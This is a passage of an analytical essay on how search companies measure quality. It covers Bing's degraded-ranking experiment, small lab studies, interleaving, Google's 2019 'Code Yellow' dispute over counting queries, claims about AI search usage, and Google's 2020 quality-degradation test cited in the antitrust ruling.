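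Choosing people after the experiment also weakens the comparison, because the bad ranking may have influenced who got chosen. Someone in the treatment group might have typed one of the 450 queries only because an earlier wording had failed, whereas in the control group the same person would have found the page the first time and never entered the analysis. The two sets are similar in size and behaved alike for three weeks, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. The charts also count days from the start of the experiment rather than from each person's first bad page, so they mix people who had just seen one with people who first saw one weeks before.

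### Trying harder, then asking for less

Before this closer analysis, Song and colleagues considered two explanations. People might come back less often but search for the same things, or they might come back just as often but only for easy tasks, taking the difficult ones elsewhere. The results fit a mixture of the two. At first, people worked harder, rewording their queries to finish the same tasks. After about a week they lost confidence, came back less, and mostly searched for things that even a poor search engine can find.

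A rough calculation from the table supports this. Multiplying daily queries by the navigational share gives about 3.9 navigational queries and 5.4 others before the bad results, and 4.4 and 4.0 after. The other queries fell by about a quarter, while navigational queries rose, perhaps because people who no longer trusted Bing with a question about a rash used it to find a health site and searched there instead. Song and colleagues had data from only one search engine, so they can't confirm where the difficult searches went.

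Their definition of a navigational query is also loose, because it includes any query for which more than 80% of clicks go to the top three results. "Carrot cake recipe" could qualify if nearly everyone picked one of the first three recipes. So the measure is probably better evidence that people turned to easier searches than that they were looking for particular sites.

If bad results caused the change, people who saw more of them should have changed more. Song and colleagues split the treatment group into people who made one or two of the affected queries and people who made more. Navigational queries made up 49% of the first set's queries and 57% of the second's. The second set also made slightly fewer queries, though the difference in sessions per user was not significant. This is weaker support than it looks, because the 450 affected queries were fairly common. A person who mostly types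 common queries would see more bad results and might have had a high navigational share all along.

The weeks after Bing restored the good results may provide more convincing evidence that users had lost confidence. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day Bing experiment that is probably the same one, since the length and the main metric match. Bing compared the two groups for a week before the experiment, while both had the same version, and for more than three weeks after it. The difference in sessions per user did not fade until about the third week after the experiment ended. If people had been responding only to the page in front of them, the difference should have disappeared as soon as the page improved.

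### Predicting who would search less

Song and colleagues wanted to find out whether a search company could spot the decline early. They took people who had been active in each of the first four weeks and used their behaviour in the first three to predict whether they would have more sessions in week four than in week three. (Anyone whose number of sessions stayed the same counted as a decrease.)

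The model was a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature of a person's behaviour a weight and predicts from the weighted total. Its 60 features included clicks, queries without a click, session length and week-to-week changes in these. Song and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of increases and decreases, so guessing would be right half the time. With all 60 features, it was right 72% of the time. For people with only one week of data, its accuracy was about 68.6% according to the results section and 66% according to the conclusion.

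The number of sessions in earlier weeks was almost useless on its own for predicting whether people would come back, with an accuracy of around 50%. Adding the share of queries with clicks improved the predictions substantially. The feature with the most weight was the change in a person's clicks between weeks two and three, and no feature based on the number of sessions was among the top 15. Song and colleagues conclude that the quality of people's searches is a better predictor of whether they will come back than how often they visited before.

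That may be true, but the 50% figure is odd. Someone who searched far more than usual in week three would usually search less in week four, so past sessions should have helped the model at least a little. It may have used them badly. The model also doesn't show that poor results caused anyone to search less, because people click less for many reasons, such as going on holiday.

### What a shorter test would have found

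After three days, queries per session and sessions per user were both up. A team that stopped the experiment then and judged it by the number of queries would have counted it as a highly significant success. Judging by sessions per user, the team would have seen a small rise that might be noise, and would probably have decided that the old ranking was at least harmless. Song and colleagues advise against celebrating early and recommend running such tests for at least two weeks.

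Bing had chosen sessions per user to avoid mistaking worse search results for better ones. Microsoft tells its experimenters that on a well-optimised product this metric can get worse "very easily". Yet in a test on more than two million people, it took almost two weeks to register a clearly worse ranking. This is a problem because most changes that a search company tests are much subtler than going back to an old algorithm.

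Other researchers have found similar delays. *Using the Delay in a Treatment Effect to Improve Sensitivity* (2017), based on experiments at the Russian search company Yandex, attributes the low sensitivity of such metrics to how slowly users learn what has changed. It tests remedies such as starting the count later or measuring the trend during the experiment, and some detect more changes without reversing the direction of the result. In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues describe effects that grow or shrink as people get used to a change.

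Kohavi and colleagues are more sceptical. They say that most experiments have a stable effect, and that they could not find one in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The 47-day experiment's results for sessions per user are consistent with this, because the early rise was never reported as significant. But a team could still make the mistake of launching because it saw no significant fall.

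The success rate showed on the first day that the algorithm was worse, and so did queries per session if a rise was read as a bad sign. Companies can use these faster measures alongside sessions per user. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) still treats sessions per user as the reference for engagement at Microsoft, but a newer measure of successful sessions shows a significant change about 2.5 times as often.

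A longer test might not have helped a team that only counted queries. Song and colleagues don't report total queries for the whole treatment group, but its sessions seem to have stayed at least 1% longer than the control group's throughout. If sessions per user fell by about as much as active days, roughly 0.3%, the worse ranking would still have been ahead on total queries by around 0.7% after 47 days. They don't report revenue either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people clicked more advertisements, as they did with the bug.

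## Smaller experiments on whether people search more when results get worse

In Bing's 47-day experiment, people with the worse ranking made about 1% more queries per session. Smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether people usually respond this way. Volunteers at an American university typed queries faster when the results were bad, but a team in Australia found almost no change in how often people reworded their queries. On a live search engine for scientific papers, the number of searches did not reliably distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

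### Starting at the 300th result

In *User Adaptation* (2008), Smith and Kantor paid 36 people $15 each to search Google for "good information sources" on 12 topics. Whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would get another $40. There was no time limit.

Everyone got normal results for the first four topics. For the next four, the participants were in three groups of 12. The control group still got normal results. A second group got lists that started at Google's 300th result but looked as if they started at the first. A third group got erratic results, which usually started at the 300th too, but started at the 120th for the third and eighth queries on a topic and were Google's real top results for the sixth and eleventh.

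People whose results were always bad searched faster. Their query rate rose by 0.16 per minute from the first four topics to the next four, while the control group's fell by 0.11. The difference of 0.27 queries per minute is almost a third of the experiment's overall average rate of about 0.85. The two groups spent nearly the same time on each topic, so the faster pace amounts to nearly two extra queries per topic. Probably few of these were repeats, because the same results came up less often than in the control group.

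In the group with erratic results, the query rate rose by only 0.07 per minute relative to the control group, an increase that was not statistically significant. Smith and Kantor suggest that people speed up when the results are bad and also lack variety. This is plausible, because the erratic lists showed people more new pages per query. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.27, so the true increase could have been as large as in the group with consistently bad results.

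Neither group found significantly fewer good sources than the control group, and Smith and Kantor conclude that people did just as well with the bad results. The experiment was too small to be sure of this. People with consistently bad results found about 0.6 fewer good sources per topic than the control group, which is a lot when the average was 1.7. The margin of error runs from 1.4 fewer to 0.2 more. Bad sources also made up a larger share of the ones they chose, so they seem to have coped partly by accepting worse sources.

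The design may have exaggerated the extra searching. Smith and Kantor disabled the links to further pages of results, so anyone who wanted to see more had to enter another query. Lists that began at the 300th result were also more likely to be short or empty, which may have alerted people that something was wrong. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Search Behavior* (2010), which Kantor supervised, also reports faster querying with a degraded system, but it may not be independent evidence because its study also had 36 volunteers.

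People who can turn to the next page of results often do that instead of rewording their query. Renaud (2014), in *Searchers Seeking*, asked 48 people to find news stories on Bing without using the obvious words. Someone looking for stories about Scottish independence, for example, couldn't type "Scottish" or "independence". A minority kept trying new terms, but most stuck with their original query and went through page after page of results. Renaud made it harder to think of a query but didn't change the ranking, so people who get a bad ranking and can use any words they like might reword more readily.

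### Eight measures on a live search engine

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) changed the rankings on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, where users chose their own searches and could leave whenever they liked.

The researchers made the rankings worse in steps, so they knew in advance which ones should be better. In one series, they compared the original ranking with a simplified version, and then with the simplified version after shuffling its top results. In another, they swapped two of the top five results with results from further down, and then swapped four. A useful measure would put the rankings in each series in the right order. The researchers tried eight:

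| Measure | Expected change when results get worse |
|---|---|
| Share of queries with no click | Up |
| Share of queries followed by another query in the session | Up |
| Queries per session | Up |
| Clicks per query | Down |
| 1 ÷ position of the highest result clicked | Down |
| Average of 1 ÷ position over all results clicked | Down |
| Time to the first click | Up |
| Time to the last click | Down |

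None of the eight metrics reliably put the rankings in the right order. Even for the original ranking, their values differed between the two months when the researchers measured it. Scientists may still have searched more when the results were shuffled, but any increase was too small or too irregular to detect with the number of searches available.

A larger test by Wikimedia Research covered about 300,000 search sessions and appears to have swapped some of the results. The share of sessions with a click was significantly lower in the test group than in the control group, but the share of results pages with a click was slightly, though not significantly, higher. One possible explanation is that people in the test group looked at fewer results pages before leaving, which would mean that they gave up sooner instead of trying again. Another is that the clicks were concentrated in fewer sessions.

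### Mixing two rankings in one list

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims had much more success with interleaving, which mixes two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on each ranking's results. The idea comes from sensory analysis, which studies how people judge things like taste. People can more easily say which of two soups is saltier after trying both than score each one on a different day.

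One way to mix the rankings is to build the list in rounds. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first, and each ranking adds its highest result that isn't already on the list. Suppose ranking A lists four papers in the order P, Q, R, S, and ranking B lists Q, T, P, U. If A goes first in the first round, it adds P and B adds Q. If B goes first in the second, it adds T and A adds R. The searcher sees P, Q, T, R and doesn't know which ranking supplied which paper. If the searcher clicks Q and T, ranking B wins that search by two clicks to none.

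Both interleaving methods the researchers tested gave accurate and consistent results. Interleaving is more sensitive because the same person compares both rankings in the same search. Someone who clicks on nearly everything adds about the same number of clicks to each ranking, and a difficult topic or a quiet month affects both equally.

A hypothetical example shows how much interleaving can help. Suppose a company runs 800 searches as an ordinary A/B test, with 400 on each ranking, and people click nothing in 40% of searches with the better ranking and 43% with the worse one. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be luck. If the company instead interleaves the two rankings in all 800 searches, half of the searches might produce a winner, with the better ranking winning 58% of those. The standard error is then 2.5 points, so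 the result is more than three standard errors from an even split. People may click something with either ranking, so the share of searches without a click hardly changes, but they still have a clear preference when they see both.

Interleaving can't show whether bad results make people search more. Everyone sees the same mixed list, so the company has no group with worse results whose queries it could count.

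### A degraded engine and almost no change

Thomas, Scholer and Moffat (2013), in *Fading Away*, compared a commercial search engine with a deliberately degraded version of it. The paper's subtitle mentions "dilution", which suggests that they mixed poor results in with good ones. People avoided choosing the poor results, but they looked about as far down the list as before, reworded their queries about as often and took about as long to finish. The researchers call these three measures "remarkably unchanged".

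The data probably come from a study that the same researchers, Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, describe in *Users Versus Models* (2013). In that study, 34 people each completed six search tasks while a device tracked their gaze. One task was to find the name of the deepest point in the ocean, and another was to find out about the long-term health risks of Australian rules football. Each task came with a starter query. People could go to further pages, enter new queries and stop whenever they thought they had found enough.

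Thomas, Bailey and colleagues later analysed 100 of that study's sessions in which people saw the normal results (*Modeling Decision Points in User Search Behavior*, 2014). Participants made 208 queries, about 2.1 per session, and followed 52% of them with another query. They could not switch to a different search engine.

### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that the small experiments could detect only large changes. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (*c*/*d*)² sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 95% confidence level, where *d* is the percentage change and *c* is the coefficient of variation.

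If everyone keeps searching until a query succeeds, as in the simple model, *c* is √(1 − *p*). An average of 2.08 queries per session implies that *p* is about 0.48 and *c* about 0.72. Detecting a 1% rise in queries per session would then take about 83,000 sessions in each group. With 100 sessions in each, the rise would have to be about 29%. Comparing the same people on both versions might make a somewhat smaller rise detectable, but not one of 1%. So the Australian result is consistent with Bing's, and Smith and Kantor's increase of almost a third is about the smallest an experiment of this size could be expected to find.

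How much worse the results get probably matters too. If half of the results on a page are poor, someone who needs one fact can skip them and click a good one without searching again. If the list starts at the 300th result, they may find nothing worth clicking.

The type of task can also matter. Smith and Kantor describe a 2001 experiment in which Turpin and Hersh gave people either a basic search system or an improved one. When the task was to answer questions, people with the basic system made three times as many queries and got the same proportion right. When the task was to find many instances of something, the difference in queries was not significant. In another experiment by Turpin and Scholer (2006), people looking for a single relevant document finished just as quickly with degraded systems.

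Volunteers also have unusual reasons to persist. They have agreed to finish the task, may be paid, and often can't use another search engine. People who give up more easily add fewer queries when results get worse, so a laboratory experiment could exaggerate how much more people would search at home.

But persistence alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the Australian volunteers couldn't switch engines either, and they reworded their queries no more than usual. The severity of the damage, the disabled page links and the small samples seem enough to explain most of the disagreement. None of the small experiments rules out a 1% rise in searches, but together they are a good reason not to assume that every drop in quality will cause a rise.

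### Searches that return a written answer

Conversational search gives people a written answer instead of a list of links, and a bad answer may be harder to notice than a bad list. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) describes two experiments in which crowd workers rated answers of varying quality. Answer quality had no significant effect on overall satisfaction in the experiment about whether a question could be answered at all, but it did in the experiment about the viewpoints an answer covered. Someone who is satisfied with a wrong answer has no reason to ask again, though these experiments measured only ratings and not further searches.

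A company that only counts follow-up queries may not be able to tell why people are asking again. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) sorts these queries by what the person is trying to do. Some people criticise the answer or double-check it, while others agree with it, ask for it in a different format or move on to a related question.

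## Google's 2019 dispute over counting queries

In early 2019, Google's executives argued about whether the company should try to make people search more. The advertising side wanted more queries because they bring in more revenue. The search managers replied that some of their improvements made people search less. Their emails became public in 2023, when the US Justice Department took Google to trial for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search.

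Ben Gomes, who joined Google in 1999 and ran search from 2018 to 2020, testified for the company on 31 October 2023. David Dahlquist, a Justice Department lawyer, questioned him about the emails. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records the exchange.

Gomes was already uneasy about growth targets in November 2018. In *The Privacy Battle to Save Google from Itself* (Gomes and Sullivan, 2018), an email thread about a magazine article, he told two colleagues that growth was a good aim but that user benefit had to come first, "so that we don't screw up the long term". He gave excessive notifications as an example of what could go wrong.

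### A goal of 2% more commercial queries

One of Google's company-wide goals for 2019 was a 2% increase in commercial queries, which are searches by people who may want to buy something. Google shows no ads on about 80% of queries, so extra searches for facts such as the capital of France would earn it very little.

The search team discussed this goal in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), an email thread that became exhibit UPX2044. The thread began on 1 February with a different request. Finance managers wanted a few million more daily active users (people who use search on a given day) on desktop computers in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, an engineering executive in search, replied that he had no way to produce a precise number of users. The advertising team could adjust a model to raise revenue per thousand queries, but his team could only improve the product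 and hope that people used it more.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared Google to a factory whose revenue is the price of its widgets multiplied by the quantity it sells. The advertising team was responsible for the price and the search team for the quantity. He thought the advertising team was complaining that search wasn't doing enough to raise the quantity, and he agreed that this wasn't the search team's focus. But he preferred his team's approach. He wrote that the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

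Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each store is a user journey (roughly what a searcher would call a task), each product viewed is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. The mall's managers want people to come back often, and people who have tried several stores have more reasons to return. The managers also want efficient visits, but these may lead shoppers to look at fewer products and buy less that day. Thakur expected efficiency to benefit search eventually because people would visit more often, but until then the search team might reduce both queries per journey and queries per daily user. He saw no way to fine-tune the number of queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys".

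Thakur gave no figures for the eventual gain. Bing's 47-day experiment gives his argument some support, although it showed an eventual loss rather than a gain. The extra queries came well before the number of sessions fell.

Fox suggested a compromise. The search team could count only its efforts to raise commercial queries, such as a feature that helps people resume an earlier shopping task, and leave out changes that made journeys more efficient. Thakur objected that it was the same product and the same user. Suppose the team launched ten features that each added 0.2% to commercial queries and ten that each removed 0.2%. It would report 2% growth and meet the goal, although the number of queries had hardly changed. Under Fox's rule, efficiency changes would no longer have counted against the team, but it would still have had a reason to work first on changes that raised queries.

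Google dropped the 2% figure from the goals it published to employees after Ellen West, another Google employee, asked the team to remove the numbers. She worried that a leak would create expectations among investors. The published goal was to "increase diversity of user journeys". No one had decided that queries were a bad measure, and Fox and Thakur went on discussing how much query growth to promise the advertising team.

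### Journeys per daily active user

The search team wanted to replace the query count with journeys per daily active user, which it was still developing. This measure is the number of journeys in a day divided by the number of people who searched that day. Someone who rewords a query three times adds one journey, the same as someone who succeeds on the first try.

But an average per user can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 heavy users each make six journeys a day and 50 light users each make two, for an average of four. If ten light users leave, the total falls from 400 journeys to 380, but the average rises to about 4.2.

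The average can also fall when people use the search engine more. A person who makes six journeys over two days averages three per active day. If that person comes back on a third day to look up one thing, the average drops to 2.3. A company would also need to track the number of daily users. Thakur's mall was trying to increase both visits and the variety of stores people used.

### Seven weeks of Code Yellow

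On 5 February, while the search team was still arguing about the 2% goal, Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman of the advertising side declared a "Code Yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem. Daily search revenue had been weak, and they expected to end the quarter significantly behind plan.

*Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019) lists three causes. Query growth was well behind forecast, especially on desktop computers. The advertising team was launching changes that raise revenue slightly later than it had the year before, and some types of advertiser, such as car companies, were spending less than expected. Dischler asked the search and Chrome browser teams to find out why queries were weak. He also asked everyone to keep the message within a small group, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

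Darin Fisher of the Chrome team suspected that Microsoft's Edge browser and the spread of Windows 10 were significant factors in Google's loss of searches, particularly after the holiday sales of new computers, which came with Edge. If he was right, the loss had little to do with the quality of Google's results.

Gomes replied to Fox and Thakur the next morning. He agreed that search was "getting too close to the money" and worried that "growth is all we are thinking about". He was willing to help investigate the loss of queries but not the loss of revenue. At the trial, he said that he had written the email at six in the morning out of frustration with one particular goal, and that the advertising team also wanted to keep users for the long run. The email is less absolute than its most quoted lines, because Gomes also called it good to aspire to query growth and wrote that he "could be persuaded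 either way".

The Code Yellow ended in its seventh week, in late March, after revenue met the forecast. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering", meaning work to raise revenue per thousand queries. But he told Gomes that the weakness in queries "continues without mitigation" and that the company would need "drastic steps on the query side" to meet its plan for the year.

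In terms of Fox's factory, Google had made up for a low quantity with a higher price. If queries are 3% below plan, for example, revenue per query has to be about 3.1% above plan to compensate (1 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.031). The advertising team could do this for a quarter without the search team's help, but it would need a larger increase each time queries fell further behind.

### The easy ways to raise queries

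Raghavan's message annoyed Gomes, who drafted a reply (exhibit PSX204) and shared it with Fox and Thakur. Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase queries in the short term in "user negative ways". The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* gives his three examples: turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements and placing "refinements all over the page".

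Without spelling correction, someone who types "carot cake recipie" gets poor results and has to type the query again. Even a count of distinct queries goes up, because the words have changed. Turning off ranking improvements would repeat what Bing did in its 47-day experiment. Refinements are suggested searches that narrow or change a query, much like the "related searches" that crowded Bing's page when its teams were trying to raise queries.

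Gomes testified that these were "things that we would never do", and that he didn't believe he had sent the draft to Raghavan. The email seems to support the first claim, because he was listing bad options to argue against the metric, and these exhibits contain no evidence that Google tried them. He also told the court that Google had "no way of growing queries directly unless we do a better job with search". This contradicts the draft, unless he meant that Google had no acceptable way.

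More importantly, Gomes wrote in the draft that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even at a company that had already ruled out the bad options. A launch metric helps decide which changes go out to everyone. Noronha's account of Bing describes the same effect, with teams rejecting changes that reduced the number of searches people needed, although nobody meant to make the results worse.

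A few weeks later, Chrome's managers described a similar case in *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), an email thread from April and May. Chrome had changed the suggestions in its address bar about seven months earlier, with the approval of all the teams involved, including advertising. The change was better for users but reduced the number of searches, as Google had expected. The advertising team now wanted to consider undoing it.

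Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, resisted. He wrote that everyone agreed the old version was worse for users, and that his team had found other ways to raise queries. But he also wrote that, with hindsight, Chrome would probably not have launched the change until other launches could make up for the lost queries. Users would then have waited longer for a better address bar because it saved them searches. This is close to what Gomes had warned about, and it is stronger evidence than his draft because it comes from a manager who was trying to protect a real product.

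### Counting needs instead of queries

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed on a different measure, the semantic user need, or SUN. Software groups queries with similar meanings within a single visit and counts each group as one need. In Dahlquist's example, someone who searches for "costume", then "Halloween costume", then leaves has made two queries but has one need. A search for "D.C. restaurant" could then count as a second need. Gomes said that if search improves, needs should rise "even if queries go down".

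The invented figures below show why. They assume the software groups every query correctly, so the number of SUNs equals the number of needs.

| | Needs | Queries per need | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,000 | 1.50 | 1,500 |
| Better results, at first | 1,000 | 1.35 | 1,350 |
| Better results, after people bring more needs | 1,080 | 1.35 | 1,458 |
| Worse results, at first | 1,000 | 1.65 | 1,650 |
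| Worse results, after people take some needs elsewhere | 920 | 1.65 | 1,518 |

In this example, the query count is misleading even in the long run, because it ends up lower than it started when results improve and higher when they get worse. The number of needs eventually moves in the right direction in both cases, but it doesn't change at first, so a short experiment might find no difference between a good change and a bad one. Sessions per user, the measure Bing adopted, has the same weakness.

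Poor results could also inflate the new measure if the software mistakenly counts some repeat attempts as new needs. For example, someone who finds nothing useful with "Halloween costume" might try "old sheet ideas". Suppose the software miscounts one in ten repeat attempts. With the 500 repeat attempts in the first row of the table, it would count 1,050 needs instead of 1,000. With the 650 repeat attempts made when the results get worse, it would count 1,065. The measure would rise by 1.4% because people failed more often. Even without such mistakes, a retry later in the day would count as another need, just as it counts as another session at Bing.

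A company could also raise the number without making its search answers worse. It could fill the page with celebrity news or send the notifications that Gomes had worried about in 2018, then count every idle tap as another need. It could even change the software to group fewer queries together.

A semantic user need also counts whether or not the search succeeds, so a person who finds the right costume and a person who gives up after two queries each count as one. When Dahlquist called the measure a proxy for the user's experience in court, Gomes replied that it was "not quite measuring search user experience" but how useful Google was for a variety of needs. The measure itself only counts the needs people bring to Google, and the company has to infer that it met those needs when people come back.

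### Revenue from short searches

Dahlquist, a lawyer, asked Gomes whether needs that took one or two queries accounted for 78% of Google's revenue. Gomes didn't know, so the figure comes from the lawyer's question rather than from a witness. Dahlquist then showed him exhibit UPX2075, a Google presentation with a page headed "Most of our Revenue", which Gomes didn't remember. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia admitted the presentation as a business record, but Dahlquist did not display it publicly because it had not gone through a confidentiality review.

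If the figure is right, Google earns at most 22% of its revenue from needs that take three or more queries. This suggests that Google doesn't depend mainly on people who search repeatedly, and could shorten the longest searches without risking most of its income.

But the figure doesn't show that failed searches earn Google little, because it combines needs that took one query with needs that took two. In the simple model of repeated searching from the Bing bug, people keep trying until a query succeeds. Suppose each query succeeds 70% of the time and earns the same amount. Then 70% of needs take one query and 21% take two, and together these needs account for 78% of all queries (1.12 of the 1.43 in an average need). Yet second and later attempts would still make up 30% of queries, and so of revenue.

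These assumptions are crude, because many second queries follow a successful first query, and someone who narrows "costume" to "Halloween costume" may be more likely to click an advertisement the second time. But the example shows that a company could earn 78% of its revenue from short searches and still lose a lot of money if every first query succeeded. To find out whether this applies to Google, the company would need to separate the revenue from first and second queries, then test how it changes when results improve.

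### Whether Google then made search worse

Ed Zitron gave the best-known, and a much more dramatic, account of these events in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (April 2024). He argued that Google's finance and advertising teams, led by Raghavan, "actively worked to make Google worse to make the company more money". He notes that Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020, and suggests that Google responded to the Code Yellow by undoing earlier improvements to its results.

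The exhibits support part of Zitron's account. The advertising side pressed the search team for more queries, and Gomes thought the pressure was bad for the product. The change of leadership came a little over a year after the draft email, but the emails and Gomes's testimony don't explain why he left the job. They also show that Dischler and Venkataraman declared the Code Yellow and that Raghavan was one of the people who received the announcement. Raghavan ran advertising, so he may well have approved it beforehand, but the emails don't establish that he was its "true mastermind", as Zitron calls him.

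The claim that Google undid improvements to its results depends on an update to the ranking algorithm that began on 12 March 2019, about ten days before the Code Yellow ended. Zitron writes that he is "guessing" about the connection. Google called it "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site. Google said that it had designed the update to improve quality and that its advertising systems do not affect organic results.

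Zitron's *In Response To Google* answers with data from Sistrix, a company that tracks how websites rank. Of the sites that gained from the March 2019 update, 75% had lost ground in updates in 2018. Zitron also notes that when Search Engine Roundtable asked that month whether the update was a reversal, Google avoided the question, replying only that it was always improving its algorithms and would "build forward".

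The 75% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some sites only narrowly meet or miss an algorithm's criteria, so they are likely to move in every update, and many that fall in one will rise in the next. The figure also doesn't show what share of the earlier losers recovered, or whether their pages were worse than the ones they replaced. Google may have demoted some of these sites by mistake in 2018 and corrected this in March. Zitron cites a journalist's reports on the Sistrix data, but that journalist thought a true rollback highly unlikely.

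Raghavan's message at the end of the Code Yellow is also hard to reconcile with the theory. He complained that nothing had yet been done about the weakness in queries, when the update was already more than a week old. If Google had worsened its results to raise queries, either Raghavan, the head of advertising, didn't know or it hadn't worked, though Bing's experiments suggest it should have worked within a day.

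Zitron's other main evidence is the email thread from May, in which Dischler asked about "a rollback" and "other ranking tweaks". In the thread, the rollback refers to Chrome's address bar, and the ranking experiments mostly concern the order of suggestions that appear there as people type. Out of context, the phrases sound like proposals to change Google's search results. Dischler's request is still damaging, because his colleagues considered the change worse for users. But the thread ends without a decision, and Sabharwal had proposed waiting two weeks before making one.

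Google's denial covers only the organic results. A company can make search worse without altering its ranking, by changing what surrounds the results. Dischler also wrote that the search team was helping to speed up the launch of a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". There is good evidence that revenue targets influenced what Google launched and when, but no direct evidence that Google made its organic results worse in 2019 to increase the number of queries.

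The U.S. Department of Justice used the Code Yellow for a different purpose in its trial slides, where the announcement appears as "A Call For More Revenue" next to testimony about raising advertising prices. Judge Amit Mehta later made a finding about quality and revenue, but he relied on a study Google ran in 2020.

### Query growth as evidence for AI search

Google still cites query growth in public, now as a sign that people like its AI features. AI Overviews are written summaries that appear above the links, and AI Mode lets people search by holding a conversation. In May 2025, Google said that AI Overviews were increasing usage by over 10% in large markets such as the United States and India, for the types of queries that show them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave investors a similar global figure that July. In February 2026, he told them that daily AI Mode queries per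 user in the United States had doubled since the feature launched.

Bing's ranking bug also raised queries by over 10%, so an outsider can learn very little from the size of Google's increase. People may be using Google for more tasks, or they may be making more queries for each task, perhaps because they are checking a summary they don't trust.

The 10% rise applied only to certain types of queries. If those types made up a fifth of all searches, it would add only 2% to the total. Some of the rise might also come from people wording their searches differently rather than searching more often. A person who used to type "carrot cake recipe" may now ask "how do I make a carrot cake without nuts", which is more likely to produce a summary.

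The figure for AI Mode is even harder to interpret, because a conversation often takes several queries. Someone who asks for a cake recipe, then for a version without nuts, then for the quantities in grams has made three queries to get one recipe. The average would also rise if people who tried AI Mode once and disliked it stopped using it, because the remaining users would be those who liked it more.

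A reasonable argument still supports Google's interpretation. A summary that answers the question should save people some searches, so if queries rise anyway, people may be asking things they wouldn't have bothered to search for before. Frustration can also raise queries quickly, but it should eventually drive people away, and the growth has lasted for many months even though dissatisfied users could switch to chatbots. This is less convincing because many people simply use the search engine that came with their phone or browser.

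Google could give outsiders much better evidence by withholding AI Overviews from a random group of users for several months. It could then publish the difference in semantic user needs per person between that group and users who still had the feature, along with how often people in each group came back and how often they found what they wanted. Query counts alone can't settle the question, as Google's head of search argued in 2019.

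## Google's 2020 test of what worse results cost

In 2020, a year after its executives argued about counting queries, Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months, and its search revenue fell. Judge Mehta describes the experiment in one paragraph of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), in which he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

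Google weakened some of its largest ranking components, including Navboost, which records the pages people clicked after entering a query, and Synonyms. Without Synonyms, a search for "bleed a radiator" might miss a good guide that uses the word "venting" instead. The experiment tested a 1-point drop in the IS score, Google's internal measure of search quality, and global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%.

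Google's search advertising earned over $146 billion in 2021, so losing 0.66% to 0.99% of that would cost about $960 million to $1.4 billion a year. Mehta doesn't say how many people were in the experiment, whether they made more queries, or why the loss is a range.

### How much one IS point is

The IS score, like NDCG, combines grades from human raters into one number. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) describes a version that covers the top five positions on the page, including both ordinary links and features such as answer boxes. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the top position carries about 44% of the total weight.

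Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. Mehta therefore equates a 1-point drop with losing twice the information in Wikipedia. The comparison probably makes the drop sound worse than it was for users. The score is an average over many queries, most of which don't depend on Wikipedia, and other pages would take its place. If removing Wikipedia lowered the score by 5 points on one query in ten and didn't change the others, the average would fall by half a point.

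The gap between Google and Bing is a more useful comparison. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, estimated that Google scored 3.9 points higher than Bing, give or take 0.3. If the 2020 experiment used the same version of the score, it lowered Google's score by about a quarter of that gap.

Oard, who testified for the government, thought the real gap was smaller. The raters judged only mobile pages, and according to a 2020 document in evidence, the two engines were comparable on desktop. Unlike Bing, Google also used IS ratings to train several ranking components, including Navboost, so its results were partly tuned to the measure used in the comparison.

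If Google had tuned Navboost partly to please raters, some of the point lost in the 2020 test may reflect qualities that raters liked but searchers never valued. The test would then have hurt searchers less than the drop in score implies, and the fall in revenue would understate how much Google would lose from a real 1-point drop in quality. An internal document from 2021 contains a warning that the score was "an approximation of user utility".

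### The court's argument about monopoly power

Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. Mehta reasoned that being able to make a product worse without worrying about losing customers is like being able to raise its price. Google had admitted that it doesn't consider whether users will go to other specific search providers when it changes its search engine. Mehta found this unsurprising, given the 2020 result.

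But he describes that result inconsistently. In his findings of fact, he writes that a significant drop in quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. About a hundred pages later, in the legal analysis, he writes that Google "would not lose search revenue," which contradicts his own figures. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, repeats the stronger claim, so someone who read only the summary could easily think that worse results cost Google nothing.

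The weaker version of the argument is reasonable. If revenue kept falling at the same rate per point, dropping all 3.9 points to Bing's level would cost Google only 2.6% to 3.9% of its search revenue. A company whose customers were ready to leave would surely lose more if its product became no better than its main rival's. However, Nayak testified that the relationship might not stay linear, and that if Google made search much worse it "might actually lose a lot more traffic". Google tested only a 1-point drop, so the result can't show whether he was right.

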